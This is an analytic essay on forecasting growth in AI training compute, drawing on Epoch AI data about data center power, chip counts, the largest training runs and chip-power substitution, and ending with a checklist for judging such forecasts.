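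In 2025, Epoch AI also expected longer construction lead times to slow the growth of compute at AI companies, and it put growth in OpenAI's spending at 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI has since planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in Anthropic's spending at fourfold a year. These figures don't show a slowdown, but delays to projects starting now wouldn't appear for several years.

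### Power, campuses and training runs

The figures below come from different Epoch AI datasets. The power of the largest site comes from *AI data centers*, and the last row comes from the list of large models.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Power of the largest data center | since mid-2024 | 2.3-fold |
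| Computing power of the largest data center | since August 2024 | 3.3-fold |
| OpenAI's total power | 2023 to 2025 | 3-fold |
| OpenAI's total computing power | 2023 to 2025 | 4-fold |
| Largest published training run | March 2023 to February 2025 | 5-fold |

Computing power has grown faster at the leading developer and the largest site than in the world overall, and the largest runs grew faster still. This is possible only while the leaders take a growing share of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and keep growing a third faster than the world, they will use about 80% within five years. A forecast that extends a leading company's growth should therefore include a check on the company's share of the world total.

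Epoch AI expected power to be the first input to run short, and the power available for AI has probably grown faster than its 2024 forecast. The forecast's growth rates implied about 10 GW for AI in the United States by 2026. The 99 AI data centers that Epoch tracks, most of them American, can now draw 20.4 GW. The comparison is rough because 20.4 GW is capacity, and average use at these sites is typically only 60% to 80% of that. But the 2024 forecast also started from capacity, and the tracked sites leave out much of the world's AI computing.

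Campuses are ahead of schedule too. By late 2026, the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.246 GW for its computing hardware. Cooling and other equipment typically add 20% to 50%, for a total of 1.5 to 1.9 GW. The 2024 forecast for a single campus in 2030 was 1 to 5 GW.

Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s. At 40% of their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, in 100 days they could perform

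1.475 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 1 × 10²⁸ FLOP

This figure equals the bottom of Epoch AI's range for a single campus in 2030. It assumes that one run uses the whole site, but Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic as users.

Growth at single sites may now slow. The largest campus in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which should reach about 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If the record for a single site kept doubling every ten months, it would exceed 4,000 megawatts by then. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the largest site's computing power to return to trend around the end of 2027, partly because of a campus in Cedar Rapids. Epoch AI has since cut its projection for that campus from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

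The largest known runs have grown much less evenly. GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2023, and xAI's Grok 3 used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ two years later. Grok 4 used only slightly more, and Epoch AI had recorded nothing larger by mid-2026. Fourfold annual growth from the 2024 starting point would reach about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggests the same figure for the biggest models of 2026, but this is speculative because their developers haven't published their compute.

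### Why runs below the ceiling don't test it

A ceiling of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP means that larger runs are infeasible, whether or not anyone carries out a run of that size. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP shows only that the ceiling at the time was at least that high. This is consistent with both a minimum-of-ceilings estimate and a joint optimization, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

Developers have been choosing training runs much smaller than their hardware allows. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled during 2025. Grok 4's training run took 246 million H100-hours, which the chips OpenAI had at the end of the year could have supplied in about six days.

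Most of the chips were used for other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between R&D and serving its products. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, as saying that companies need experiments to be sure of their methods before they commit to a long, expensive run.

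Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability increasingly come after a model's initial training, through techniques such as refining it for specific tasks and letting it compute for longer before answering. A company that spends on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, may have less need for a larger initial run. A company may also pause training for safety reasons. In either case, the largest run stays smaller than the available power and chips would allow.

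Imprecise compute data also make a forecast hard to check. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 puts above 10²⁵ FLOP, only 9 have a high-precision estimate and 8 have no numerical estimate. For some models, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. With the one-year elasticities suggested earlier, assuming fixed proportions would underestimate next year's run by about 9%, which is too small a difference to detect in such data.

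Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central forecast of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The forecast is useful because it has a date and a number. But the count includes only models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate, so a low count could mean either that developers trained fewer large models or that they published less about them.

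### What would tell the two methods apart

A better test is whether developers change their mix of inputs when one becomes scarce. If power became twice as valuable relative to chips, developers would install 41% more computing capacity per megawatt with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, 3.5% more with σ = 0.05, and no more with fixed proportions.

Chips get more efficient every year, so comparing one year with the next won't isolate the effect of scarce power. The researcher should compare sites that opened at about the same time, some with scarce power and others with plenty, whose operators could buy the same chips. This comparison measures long-run substitution only if the operators with scarce power knew about the shortage before choosing their equipment.

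The most striking difference is between China and the United States. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, has 1,019,000 on 824 megawatts. Horinger uses 2.6 times as much power per unit of computing. One would expect this if a developer without access to the most advanced chips used more electricity to compensate.

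But we can't estimate σ from this comparison. Horinger uses Huawei's own chips, so the two sites differ in their technology as well as in how scarce their inputs are. A developer with no choice of chips would show the same difference even if it couldn't substitute one input for another at all. A change at Huawei's sites when the supply of advanced chips tightened or eased would be better evidence.

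Epoch AI estimates most sites' computing power from their electrical power and the efficiency of the chips each company typically uses. If a developer secretly installed extra chips and ran them slowly, the estimate would not reflect this. For the same reason, the roughly 43% a year gap between the growth rates for power and computing at the largest site is only weak evidence that chips are getting 40% more efficient. The costs may not be independent either, since Horinger, Abilene and Amazon's New Carlisle campus all come out at about $38 million per megawatt, which suggests that Epoch AI calculates cost from power. Only sites with independent chip counts and power measurements can settle the question.

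The hourly rental price of an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, so working chips were in short supply. But that price also covers electricity and space in a data center, and the increase doesn't show which of the three was scarce. The price of a chip without a power connection would be a better test of whether power is the only limit.

There is clearer evidence that developers look for more of the scarce input. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that developers of the largest campuses proposed in 2025 intend to build and run their own off-grid power supplies, while others plan to combine grid power with smaller on-site generators. Some of these plans may fail, but they suggest that a developer short of grid power can pay for another source. That supports using a supply curve for power instead of a fixed limit, though it doesn't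 show that chips can replace power.

The mix of hardware is changing as well. In the year to November 2026, total computing power grew 2.6-fold, while Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The second measure includes memory and communication between chips, so equipment is improving in ways that a FLOP count doesn't capture. The most likely reason is demand for AI agents, and the figures don't show that developers were responding to a shortage.

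Run length could provide a cleaner test in the next few years. Epoch AI found that training time was growing 1.4-fold a year. If runs stop getting longer, the computing power used in each run would have to grow fivefold a year, instead of about 3.6-fold, for training compute to keep growing fivefold. Researchers could look for that change, but they would need the length and hardware of several new runs, and developers now publish little about either.

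So far, none of these comparisons shows a clear shift between chips and power in response to scarcity. This isn't good evidence that chips and power are used in fixed proportions, because the available data probably wouldn't show a shift even if one had occurred.

### A checklist for judging a forecast

1. **What does it count?** Look for the developer, the date, the run length and whether the result is FLOP or model quality.
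2. **Do the inputs share a unit?** Convert power, chips and bandwidth into the run that each would support. Compare those levels before comparing growth rates.
3. **Can the developer get a larger share?** Check what else uses the input and whether the forecast ever gives one developer more than exists.
4. **Does it handle uncertainty?** The forecaster should find the smallest ceiling, or solve the joint model, separately in each simulated case.
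5. **How much comes from substitution?** Ask for the result with σ = 0 and for evidence that the developer has time to make the assumed changes.
6. **Do all the runs fit together?** Add up the resources for every developer. When Epoch AI did this for its forecast of model counts, two of its three scenarios needed an unreasonable amount of power in 2030, so it lowered the investment it had assumed.
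7. **Are the checks independent?** A figure for chips that someone calculated from power can't confirm a forecast of chips per megawatt.
8. **What would prove it wrong before the final date?** A good forecast gives yearly values for its inputs and names a result that the rival method would not predict.
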